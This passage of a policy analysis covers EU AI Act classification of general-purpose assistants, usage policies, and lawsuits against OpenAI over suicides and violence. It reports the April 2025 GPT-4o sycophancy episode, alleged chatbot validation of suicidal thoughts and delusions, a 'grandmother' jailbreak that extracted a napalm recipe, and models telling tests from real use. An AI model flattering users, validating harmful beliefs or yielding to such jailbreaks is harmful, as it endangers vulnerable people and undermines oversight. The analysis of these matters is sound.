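The wording of Article 25 gives BSA some support, because its mention of general-purpose systems shows that lawmakers expected at least some of them not to be high-risk. The Commission's reading fits this only if providers can realistically exclude high-risk uses, which makes BSA's request for examples more important. The same wording is hard to reconcile with the view that general-purpose systems have no intended purpose, since a customer cannot change a purpose that does not exist. Boine and Rolnick wrote before lawmakers had agreed the final text.

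BSA also has a good point about components. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow procedural tasks, such as finding duplicate documents. Under paragraph 90 of the draft, a system loses that exemption if it is part of a larger system whose output materially influences a high-risk decision. The developer of a duplicate finder may have had no say in whether another company built it into hiring software. The Commission would still exempt procedural functions that are "genuinely separable" from the larger system, but BSA considers that phrase too vague to apply.

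If all the duties move to the customer, the customer may be unable to carry them out. Boine and Rolnick point out that it would need access to the training data to check whether the data represent the people it plans to assess. It would usually also have to fine-tune the model (train it further) for the particular task. Many of the customers they have in mind are schools and local authorities, which rarely have the money or expertise to do this.

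### Whether providers can limit use

Abel Dantas answered the industry's argument in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act* during the consultation, before BSA published its September paper. Dantas represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the forum that advises the Commission on the Act. In his view, the industry misrepresents paragraph 12, which applies to systems that providers present as able to do anything and do not genuinely limit.

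Dantas also rejects the claim that providers cannot limit their models. He argues that although ChatGPT has learned from a vast amount of text, OpenAI trained it to refuse to give instructions for making bombs or biological weapons. A provider could similarly build a version of its assistant that refuses high-risk tasks, or else meet the legal requirements, either for the high-risk uses alone or for the whole system.

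He is right that the Commission has not made every capable model high-risk. But he and BSA, though on opposing sides, both read more about technology into the draft than it contains. The Commission does not ask providers to train refusals into their models. Such training might still help a provider's case, because a use is less "feasible" if the model usually refuses it.

The comparison with bombs shows that providers can train models to refuse requests, though imperfectly. Boine and Rolnick describe a user who obtained a recipe for napalm from ChatGPT by pretending to miss a grandmother who had been a chemical engineer. Hiring presents another difficulty because the forbidden request can closely resemble a harmless one. A job seeker may paste in a CV and a job advertisement and ask how well they match, and a recruiter would want much the same analysis. A model could reasonably treat 50 CVs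 from different people as a sign of recruitment, but a single CV is ambiguous.

### An assistant that screens job applicants

Suppose a hotel receives 400 applications for 12 reception jobs. The manager uploads the CVs to a general-purpose assistant and asks for the best 40. The assistant ranks the applicants, and the manager reads only the CVs at the top.

This is a high-risk use under the Act, which covers systems intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates. It remains high-risk even though the manager makes the final choice. Under the European Commission's draft, the system only has to appreciably influence the decision. The exemption for minor tasks would not apply either, because it excludes systems that profile people, for example by predicting how well they will work.

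The manager might also ask for help that carries less risk. Software could be exempt if it only converts CVs into a common format, or only writes job descriptions from tasks and qualifications that a person has already chosen. It would not be exempt if it chose the qualifications itself. One manager could ask the same assistant for all these things. The Act classifies the assistant as a whole, whereas an alignment target can specify different behaviour for each request.

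Whether the hotel or the assistant's provider is responsible depends on what the provider has told its customers. Paragraph 12 and Article 25 together suggest the following results.

| What the provider does | Status of screening applicants | Who has the provider's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the assistant for all office work and sets no limits | Intended use | The assistant's provider |
| Excludes hiring in its terms, but advertises the assistant with a manager shortlisting CVs | Intended use | The assistant's provider |
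| Excludes hiring clearly in all its materials and never promotes it | Foreseeable misuse | Probably the hotel |
| Does the same, and also trains the model not to rank applicants | Foreseeable misuse | Probably the hotel, if it gets around the refusal |

The advertisement in the table is realistic. DLA Piper reports that many providers of general-purpose AI mention recruitment when they market their products. The firm also argues that the user, rather than the provider, defines the intended purpose of such a system. On that view, the hotel could be responsible in every row. The firm's view is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition or with the Commission's draft, which equates intended use with the purpose "as defined by the provider".

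Training the model to refuse does not change the legal result in the table, but it could matter a great deal to applicants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50,000 businesses use the assistant and 2 per cent of them each screen 400 people a year despite the exclusion. The assistant would rank 400,000 people a year, or 40,000 if the training stopped nine in ten of these businesses.

If a developer wrote its alignment target only for intended uses and excluded hiring from them, it would have no reason to provide that training. Its model would still answer the hotel manager, and it might rank an applicant lower because illness had left a gap in her career.

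A target that covered the excluded use could require the model to decline to rank people but offer to list facts from each CV, such as languages and previous jobs, without sorting or scoring the applicants. The Commission suggests that software that only presents such facts may fall outside the high-risk category. The manager would save some time but would still have to judge the applicants. If the developer wanted to sell a ranking tool to hotels, it could make hiring an intended use and accept the legal duties.

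## Whether a usage policy can put a foreseeable use outside the developer's responsibility

A developer can forbid hotels from ranking job applicants with its assistant in its usage policy. Most large developers forbid dozens of uses, from writing malware to harassing people. If a user breaks a rule and is hurt, or hurts someone else, the developer can argue that the user is to blame because the terms prohibited the use. OpenAI made this argument in court after Adam Raine's death.

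### What a usage policy does

A developer puts its usage policy in the terms of service, or in the licence if people can download the model. The policy lists forbidden uses and lets the developer punish people who break the rules, for example by limiting their requests or closing their accounts.

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) distinguishes usage policies, which govern what users do, from model behaviour policies, which govern what the model does. An alignment target belongs to the second group. For instance, a developer may train its model to be polite without forbidding users to write something rude.

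Developers nevertheless draw on their usage policies when they train models. For GPT-4, OpenAI removed some of the material that broke its policies, including inappropriate erotic content, from the training data and trained the model to refuse direct requests for illicit advice. Meta trained Llama 2 to avoid risks that largely matched the list in its licence. Anthropic tested how often Claude 3 refused harmless requests because it wrongly classed them as violations.

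A developer that trains its model to refuse a forbidden use has included that use in its alignment target. It can hardly avoid doing so, because a rule for users does not specify how the model should respond when someone breaks it. For example, "Do not use this product for self-harm" is compatible with a model that ends the conversation, one that offers a helpline number, or one that continues the conversation.

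### What developers forbid

Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024 and found 127 different restrictions. All 30 banned content that violates the law, 26 banned misinformation or disinformation, and 21 explicitly banned child sexual abuse material. Klyman infers that some developers may have been responding more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm.

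Anthropic had the longest list, with 69 prohibited uses, compared with 46 for OpenAI and 44 for Meta. The large developers also differed in what they restricted. The table shows which of five subjects four of them explicitly restricted in April 2024.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political campaigning and lobbying | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Weapons | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
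| Promoting eating disorders | No | No | No | Yes |
| Illicit drugs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legal and financial advice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Where the table has a "no", the general ban on illegal content still applied, so the developer did not allow everything on the subject.

Developers also change their rules for commercial reasons. In January 2024 OpenAI reportedly deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses to make partnerships with armed forces easier. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect in October 2025, prohibited developing, procuring or using weapons, including conventional ones.

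These differences matter because a provider's rules help determine what counts as misuse, although they can't make a use any less foreseeable. In April 2024, using a model to write a campaign leaflet broke OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules but no explicit rule of Google's or Meta's, yet all four companies could equally well have expected people to do it.

Some rules also forbid harmless work. Meta's policy for Llama 2 prohibited uses related to operating heavy machinery if they presented a risk of death or injury. Klyman points out that a robotics company could plausibly have broken this rule by using the model to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot. Breaking the policy is therefore poor evidence that a user did anything dangerous.

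### How developers enforce their rules

In 2024 the public knew very little about how developers enforced their usage policies. Klyman cites transparency reports in which 10 of 14 developers gave some general information about enforcement. Eight stated whether users could appeal, and seven stated whether they explained enforcement actions to users. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy.

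Developers that let people download their models have a harder time enforcing a usage policy, because they usually cannot see what happens on someone else's computer. They may also struggle to enforce their licences in court, since it is unclear whether copyright protects a trained model.

A company that runs its own service can close accounts, and a court may order it to keep one closed. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that the chatbot had fed his delusions about her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a further hearing in May. The judge did not find that OpenAI had caused the harassment.

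Klyman expects usage policies to influence companies, which worry about legal risk, much more than individuals. Most individuals don't want to generate forbidden content, and the terms of service are unlikely to deter those who do. Klyman also argues that the policies move responsibility from developers to users who may be unable to bear it. Meta's Llama licences, for example, require users to cover Meta's costs if a third party makes a claim arising from their use of the model.

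In a paper published a year before the Raine family sued, Klyman argues that some users should not bear the responsibility, such as those who turn to a model for help with self-harm. It may be reasonable to blame a person who maliciously spreads self-harm material online, but not a vulnerable person who asks for it.

### Developers who would rather not write rules

People who publish models on open platforms often struggle to specify which uses are out of bounds. For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the United States and Europe about how they document their models. Most had adapted existing models rather than building one from scratch.

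One developer had been able to state the proper use of a model he had previously worked on, which detected empathy in text, but he could not do so for a large language model because it was so general. He called predicting misuse "a speculative guess", since anyone could download the model, and relied partly on company lawyers to tell him about misuses he had not considered.

A few developers wrote detailed limits anyway. One model's documentation ruled out using it to assess people for jobs, education or credit, or for harassment, spam or surveillance without consent. Another developer's team pasted the same disclaimer into the documentation of every model so that, if someone used a model dangerously, "people would know that we are not liable for anything".

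Some interviewees hesitated to describe appropriate use because they feared this might make them accountable for misuse. One wanted a broad licence that disclaimed all responsibility, and argued that documentation could not prevent any risk because he had no control over the people who abused his model. A document cannot stop a determined abuser, but a description of the model's limits could still help well-meaning users avoid causing harm.

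Tang and colleagues interviewed only 17 people, who had volunteered to talk about documentation, so the interviews cannot show how common these fears are. They do suggest that developers may write less about foreseeable misuse if they expect a court to use the document against them.

### The misuse defence in Raine

OpenAI prohibits the use of ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. PC Gamer reported that the company relied on this rule in its November 2025 answer to the Raine family's lawsuit. According to Davies (2025), in *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager’s suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot*, the company also argued that Adam Raine should not have used ChatGPT without a parent's consent or bypassed its protective measures.

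In a sentence quoted by Futurism, OpenAI argued that if anything could be said to have caused the death, it was at least partly Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT".

The terms of service are good evidence that the use was unauthorised, and some evidence that OpenAI did not intend it. But they count against the claim that it was unforeseeable, because OpenAI had written a rule about it. Defendants in American courts often list every defence they might later need, even when some conflict, so OpenAI's list may reflect legal drafting more than what the company believed.

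OpenAI's main position was that ChatGPT did not cause the death. According to Bloomberg Law, the company said Adam had told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it. If a court agreed that ChatGPT did not cause the death, it might never need to decide whether he had misused the product.

The family describes the same conversations differently. According to Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that represents them, the complaint alleges that the model made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. On this account, Adam used the chatbot for conversation, as OpenAI intended, and the fault was in its replies. A rule about what users may ask does not address that complaint.

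Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages as related to self-harm, and that he mentioned suicide 213 times and the chatbot 1,275 times. These counts do not show what the replies contained, since a chatbot that repeatedly urged someone to seek help would also mention suicide often. But if the figure of 377 is right, OpenAI's software detected a forbidden use hundreds of times while it was happening.

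In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the complaint quoted selectively from the chats. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

Adam was 16, and American law generally lets people under 18 cancel their contracts, which also weakens a defence based on his agreement to the terms. OpenAI could still argue misuse, because courts consider how an injured person used a product whether or not that person signed anything. His age would matter to that argument too, since a company that knows teenagers use its product can expect some of them to ignore a rule about parental consent.

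He also allegedly bypassed the safeguards. Klyman cites several studies, all published before the user's death, in which researchers got around models' safety measures with carefully worded prompts, so a developer could expect some users to try. A rule against bypassing safeguards does not settle whether OpenAI had done enough in designing and training the model to resist such attempts.

### Garcia and the California cases

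An earlier lawsuit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, had already tested part of the family's approach. A parent alleged that her son had died by suicide because of his conversations with the company's chatbot app, Character.AI. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, but in 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to continue (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)).

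The company had argued that its chatbot was a service and therefore outside product liability law. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the judge treated the chatbot as a product for these claims because they concerned specific design features. The company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but the judge was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

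The Garcia ruling was on a motion to dismiss, where a judge asks whether the facts alleged, if true, would support a legal claim. It therefore did not establish that the chatbot was defective or that it caused the death. It also did not decide whether a company can rely on its usage policy. The ruling helps families mainly because it focuses on the product's design, which a rule for users does not change.

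The coordinated proceeding against OpenAI in San Francisco began with twelve cases in February 2026. Several of those listed in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) had been filed in Los Angeles. By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

The judge, Ethan Schulman, has so far mostly organised the litigation. In August he approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side in the cases, in which Microsoft is also a defendant (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). In December KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. No trial had yet tested the allegations or the misuse defence.

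OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in these cases. Courts have disagreed about a similar argument from social media companies. A California court dismissed a negligent design claim against Facebook in 2023 because it considered the platform more like a service than a product. A federal court in the same state instead examined social media platforms' functions one by one.

Even if ChatGPT is a product, OpenAI could argue that the usual tests for defective design do not suit it. Nobody programs a chatbot's individual replies, and National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on how little developers understand about why a model chooses one word over another. A family could therefore find it hard to identify the faulty part of the design and propose a better one.

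A developer does not write each reply, but it decides how the model should treat a suicidal user, how to train it and which failures to test for. A family suing the developer could argue that it should have made any of these decisions differently, without explaining what happened inside the model. The family would still have to persuade the court that the alternative was feasible and would probably have made a difference.

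### Victims who never accepted the terms

A contract normally binds only the people who make it. Someone shot by a ChatGPT user may never have used the product or agreed to OpenAI's terms. The developer can still argue that the user was the real cause of the harm, but it cannot argue that such a victim accepted the risk by accepting the terms.

OpenAI used a different defence in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, which concerns the shooting at Florida State University. It argued that it could not have known the gunman's plan and that it had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, Law360 reported. It is easier to argue that a company could not have known one person's plan than that it could not have foreseen that whole kind of use.

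Lawsuits over a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada allege that OpenAI knew much more about the attacker. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that the company's safety team recommended referring the attacker's account to the authorities, but officials responsible for public relations overruled the team. OpenAI disputes this description of its decisions. Edelson PC, which also represents these plaintiffs, says the company has acknowledged that it did not alert the police. The complaints also allege that the attacker opened a second account and continued the same conversations.

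If the plaintiffs could prove that staff had singled out the account, OpenAI would find it much harder to say that it could not have known. Enforcing a usage policy can create this kind of knowledge, because the company has to look for violations, and when it finds one, it knows about a particular person as well as a general risk. A company that never looked would have less to explain about that person, but it would have ignored a danger it had recognised in its own rules.

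Another case involves harm to both a user and a bystander. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes separate lawsuits filed by their estates, hers in a California state court and his in a federal court. His estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him.

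In April 2026 the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to halt the federal case while the state case continued. His ruling concerned parallel proceedings and did not address whether OpenAI could have foreseen the deaths. According to the Daily Journal, he observed that a claim for failure to warn depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others. By the same reasoning, a company's rule against self-harm would be evidence that it had considered self-harm, but little evidence that it had considered a user who might kill a relative.

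An individual user's agreement does not bind state governments either. The eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026, including those of Arizona, Iowa and West Virginia, coordinated their complaints but filed them separately, as Bernard and Hendrix explain.

### A rule as evidence of foresight

When a developer bans self-harm, malware or screening job applicants, it shows that it has thought of these uses, and it will struggle to call them unforeseeable later. The more specific the rule, the stronger the evidence, so a ban on "anything illegal" shows very little about what the developer expected.

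Whether a rule against a use shows that the developer foresaw it also depends on who wrote the rule. More than 3,000 models on Hugging Face used Meta's Llama 2 licence when Klyman was writing, and many of the people who adopted it had probably not considered every clause. A small developer that copied the licence did not necessarily foresee each use it forbids. OpenAI wrote its own rule, which is better evidence of what it foresaw, but the rule adds little to the evidence from the company's longstanding tests for conversations about suicide.

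Developers also learn from earlier cases. The San Francisco Focal reports on the lawsuit over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, about eight months after the Raines sued. He too had first used ChatGPT partly for schoolwork. His family alleges that ChatGPT later romanticised death and agreed to schedule social media posts for after he died. OpenAI may have good answers to the allegations, but by then it could not plausibly have claimed not to expect suicidal teenagers to use ChatGPT.

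The plaintiffs also use "foreseeable" to describe what the product would do. Tech Justice Law Project, which is involved in the California litigation, calls the harms in one case "foreseeable consequences of deploying inadequately tested AI products at scale". A court would need separate evidence for this claim, because the product's behaviour could be foreseeable even if the user's conduct was not, and vice versa.

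A rule against a use is not evidence of how often that use will occur or how much harm it will do. For example, a developer may prohibit using its model to help poison reservoirs even though it expects almost nobody to ask about this.

### A rule as a precaution

Developers have a reasonable reply to the argument that a rule proves foresight. Companies are supposed to anticipate how people might misuse their products and tell them not to. A ladder maker that warns people against standing on the top step has foreseen that some will do so, but the warning is meant to protect them, and it would be unreasonable to treat it as an admission of wrongdoing.

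It could also be harmful, because it would give developers a reason to write fewer rules, as some of the people Tang and colleagues interviewed were already inclined to do. American federal courts generally do not allow a plaintiff to use a repair made after an accident to prove that the earlier design was defective, partly because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. That protection would not cover a usage rule written before the harm, but the same concern applies.

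The reply establishes that writing a rule is sensible. Whether the rule is enough depends on how much harm it prevents. Let R_k be the risk from a class of use *k* without the rule, c_k the share of that risk that the rule removes, and t_k the most risk the developer will accept. The rule is sufficient by itself only if

(1 − c_k) × R_k ≤ t_k.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer wants to remove at least half the risk from each foreseeable use. A ban on ranking job applicants might remove 70 per cent of the risk from that use, because employers have lawyers who read contracts. A ban on using the model for self-harm might remove 1 per cent, because people in crisis rarely read the terms of service. The developer could reasonably rely on the ban alone for ranking applicants, but would need other safeguards for self-harm.

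Enforcement can increase c_k. If the developer detects violations and closes accounts, a ban on malware may deter some criminals and slow down others. Closing a suicidal person's account does much less good and might remove one of the few places where that person was willing to talk. For this use, most of the protection has to come from the model's replies and from people the company can bring in to help.

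A badly worded rule could make things worse. A teenager who read that ChatGPT must not be used for suicide or self-harm might conclude that mentioning suicidal thoughts was forbidden, and keep quiet about them or disguise them as fiction. That would work against OpenAI's alignment target, because the model can direct someone to help much more easily if they are open about what they feel. The policy could avoid this confusion by saying that users may talk about suicidal thoughts but may not use the model to encourage or plan self-harm.

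## How well developers foresee what people will do with a model

A usage policy lists uses that a developer has thought of, but doesn't show how common they are. To find out, developers use software to sort large samples of conversations by topic and purpose. Most of this evidence about foreseeable use comes from the companies themselves.

### What people use chatbots for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from OpenAI and Harvard, covers ChatGPT's consumer accounts from launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted it. A language model labelled each message, with up to ten earlier messages for context, and the researchers checked its labels against people's judgements of a separate set of chats. According to OpenAI, the study covered 1.5 million conversations and no researcher read users'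 messages.

Requests for practical guidance, such as tutoring or a workout plan, made up 28.3 per cent of messages, writing 28.1 per cent, searches for information 21.3 per cent and computer programming only 4.2 per cent. By mid-2025, 73 per cent of messages had nothing to do with work, up from about half in mid-2024.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the record to September 2026. It leaves out business accounts and the company's coding tool, Codex, so it probably undercounts business and technical use. Rijo (2026) reported in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that work fell from 51.6 to 32.2 per cent of requests in this data. Non-work requests therefore made up about 68 per cent, less than Chatterji and colleagues found more than a year earlier. OpenAI may have changed how it samples or labels messages, so small differences between its releases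 are poor evidence of a trend.

People use Claude quite differently from ChatGPT. Anthropic (2026) found that computing and mathematical tasks made up 35 per cent of conversations on Claude's website in a week of February 2026. A developer that predicted Claude's use from ChatGPT's figures would have been badly wrong about programming. The mix of uses also changed quickly. Between November and February, personal use rose from 35 to 42 per cent and coursework fell from 19 to 12 per cent, partly because some students were on holiday and more casual users had signed up.

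Developers of general assistants plan for writing and tutoring, but emotional support may be an unplanned use, at least of Claude. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) says that Claude "is not designed for emotional support and connection", but Anthropic used software to search a sample of 4.5 million conversations and found about 131,000 of roughly this kind. Companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5 per cent of the sample. Some conversations that began as coaching or counselling turned into companionship.

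People also use models for medical advice. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), health and wellness was the largest category of guidance, at 27 per cent. Users asked about medicine doses and infant care, although Anthropic says Claude is not designed to provide medical guidance. Some said they asked Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional.

How common personal conversations seem depends heavily on what the researchers count.

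| Product and period | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, to mid-2025 | Messages about relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Claude, 2025 | Conversations driven by emotional or psychological needs | 2.9% |
| Claude, March and April 2026 | Conversations asking what to do in one's own life, one per user | About 6% |

The last figure includes questions about careers and money, so emotional use of Claude did not necessarily double in a year. An article in *Harvard Business Review* had ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI, but it relied on posts in online forums. People are probably more likely to post about a chatbot that comforted them than about one that wrote a packing list.

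### Predicting how many people, without knowing which

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated as about 560,000 people, and that 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people belong to more than one group, so adding the totals would count them more than once.

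A rare use can be very predictable when there are enough users. If each of N users independently has a probability *p* of having a particular kind of conversation in a week, the expected number of users who do is Np, with a standard deviation of √(Np(1 − p)). For 800 million users and a probability of 0.0015, that is 1.2 million with a standard deviation of about 1,100. Users are not independent in practice, since one news story can upset many people at once, but a week with almost no such conversations would still be extremely unlikely.

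Measurement is a much larger source of error. OpenAI accepts some false alarms because a stricter detector would miss too many people in danger. Let π be the true share of users in the group, *s* the share of them that the software detects and *f* the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake. The software then flags

sπ + f(1 − π)

of all users. Suppose that the 0.15 per cent were simply the share flagged. If the software detected 80 per cent of real cases and wrongly flagged 0.05 per cent of other users, the true number would be about 1 million. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent, the number would be about 500,000. If it wrongly flagged 0.05 per cent but detected only 40 per cent of real cases, the number would be about 2 million. (These error rates are invented.) A developer should plan for any of these numbers, even though it cannot predict which users will be affected.

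OpenAI found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts in 0.05 per cent of messages, or one in 2,000. In the earlier example, the attentive model did better on average than the brisk one only when the rate was above one in 411. A developer that looked only at the average could therefore know that a million users a week were in danger and still choose the brisk behaviour, which would fail them.

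Some of these uses follow daily and weekly patterns. Anthropic now samples conversations every day, and its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that personal use rises from around 35 per cent on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends, when people ask more often for emotional support and medical information. Requests for advice about sleep peak at about five in the morning.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

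On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a single-minded pursuit of human approval.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, the model writes replies, and several *reward signals* score them for qualities such as correctness, safety and agreement with the Model Spec. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI intended the April update to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and newer data, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together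 they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless separately can do harm together, as an invented example shows. A user wants to quit their job tomorrow without a plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the combined score gives approval weight *w* and the main signal weight 1 − *w*, the frank reply scores higher only when *w* is below one-third. Suppose *w* starts at 0.2 and two changes each add 0.1. The frank reply still scores higher after one change, by 0.65 to 0.62, but after both the flattering reply does, by 0.66 to 0.60.

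The updated model did well on most of OpenAI's prepared tests, including those for behaviour. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. A small number of ChatGPT users tried the update and seemed to like it.

Some expert testers thought the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but had not explicitly asked the testers to check for it, and some of them were more concerned about tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some of the company's researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of that process. OpenAI chose to go with users' approval over the testers' doubts and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

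User approval was a poor basis for judging the update, because people often like being flattered. Developers also learn little about rare users from a small trial. If 100,000 people had tried the update for a week, about 150 would have shown signs of suicidal planning, at the rate OpenAI later reported. Even if all 150 had switched from approving to disapproving, overall approval would have fallen by only 0.15 percentage points.

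OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the *system prompt*, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when users' ratings were good.

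OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI did not test for it before release, so a wider alignment target would not by itself have prevented the episode.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI observed that one default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users. That is true, but a choice of personalities would not have been much help to someone the model was encouraging to do something reckless. OpenAI was more candid in its later account, writing that people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had not seen as much a year earlier and which had not been "a primary focus".

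However, OpenAI knew about emotional use before the update. On 21 March it published *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a collaboration with the MIT Media Lab.

### Three kinds of failure

"We did not foresee it" can describe three quite different failures:

- **Unpredictable use:** nobody could reasonably have expected it.
- **Unexamined use:** the developer could have predicted it but did not look.
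- **Underweighted use:** the developer knew about it but gave it too little weight.

In the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI's mistake about personal advice was mainly to give that use too little weight. OpenAI can fairly say that the use had grown quickly, which may explain why its release process had not caught up. But the company had already published research on emotional use, discussed sycophancy internally and heard its testers' doubts, so better forecasting would have added very little to what it knew.

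Conversations with users experiencing psychosis or mania look more like an unexamined use. OpenAI describes these conditions as relatively common mental health emergencies, and any psychiatrist could have predicted that some of ChatGPT's users would experience them. But the company didn't add emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests until October 2025. If staff had asked for such tests earlier and managers had refused, the use would have been underweighted instead. Outsiders can seldom tell which happened, because that depends on what people inside the company knew.

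Long conversations may be another unexamined use, though it is hardly surprising that a lonely or frightened person might talk for hours. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was strengthening its safeguards to keep them reliable in long conversations. By October 2025 it had built a new set of difficult long conversations for testing.

Suicide does not fit any of the three, because OpenAI had tested for it for years. If ChatGPT still replied badly, as families suing the company allege, the fault was in how OpenAI trained the model or how much risk it accepted. Medical use of Claude does not fit them either, because Anthropic knows about it and said in April 2026 that it planned to create tests for high-stakes questions about health, law, parenting and money. If it never built those tests, medical advice would become an underweighted use.

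None of the common uses in these studies was clearly unpredictable, which is some evidence against the objection that developers cannot foresee enough to specify acceptable behaviour for foreseeable use. Großmann's example of harmless protein research that later helps someone make a pathogen would be clearly unpredictable, but it is hypothetical.

This evidence is biased, though, because software that sorts conversations into fixed categories can count only the uses somebody thought to include. Anthropic's nine categories of personal guidance covered 98 per cent of the conversations it found. A new use might be among the other 2 per cent, or the software might have put it in a familiar category. Hindsight bias may also make these uses look more predictable than they were.

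The remedies differ too. A developer can find unexamined uses by asking doctors, teachers and other outsiders what to expect. For underweighted uses, it has to change how it makes decisions, as OpenAI promised to do by letting behavioural problems block a release. For unpredictable uses, it can only give the model sensible general instructions and find out quickly when something goes wrong.

### Learning from use after release

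Some uses are too rare to appear in testing before release. If one message in a million involved a particular danger, a trial of 100,000 messages would have about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. ChatGPT handles more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. At that volume, the same danger would arise about 2,500 times a day. Monitoring after release has also become more important because tests have become less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

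Anthropic's work on relationship advice shows how a developer can use monitoring to guide training. Its software detected sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations in which users sought personal guidance, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships. Users challenged Claude more often on this subject, and Claude was about twice as likely to be sycophantic when they did. Anthropic identified ways people pushed back, such as giving a lot of one-sided detail, and wrote artificial conversations that imitated them. During training, Claude produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the *constitution*, Anthropic's behaviour specification.

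Anthropic then tested newer models by having them continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. The company had changed other things between the two models, so it cannot say how much of the improvement came from this training.

Once a developer has identified a use and estimated how often it occurs, it can no longer call that use unforeseen when it specifies how its next model should behave. A specification that was reasonable at launch may therefore be careless a year later. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour it expects to achieve within three months, and revises it in response to public feedback, problems in testing and new products.

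A developer can foresee some changes in use from the products it plans to release. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of messages involving images and other media rose to 7.8 per cent after the company released an image tool in April 2026. People also try more kinds of task as they become familiar with a chatbot. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, ChatGPT users had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. A trial that included only new users would miss much of this.

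A developer could decide in advance when to review its target, for instance whenever the expected harm from a type of use passes a set level. Growth in the number of users could then trigger a review even if the share in distress stayed the same.

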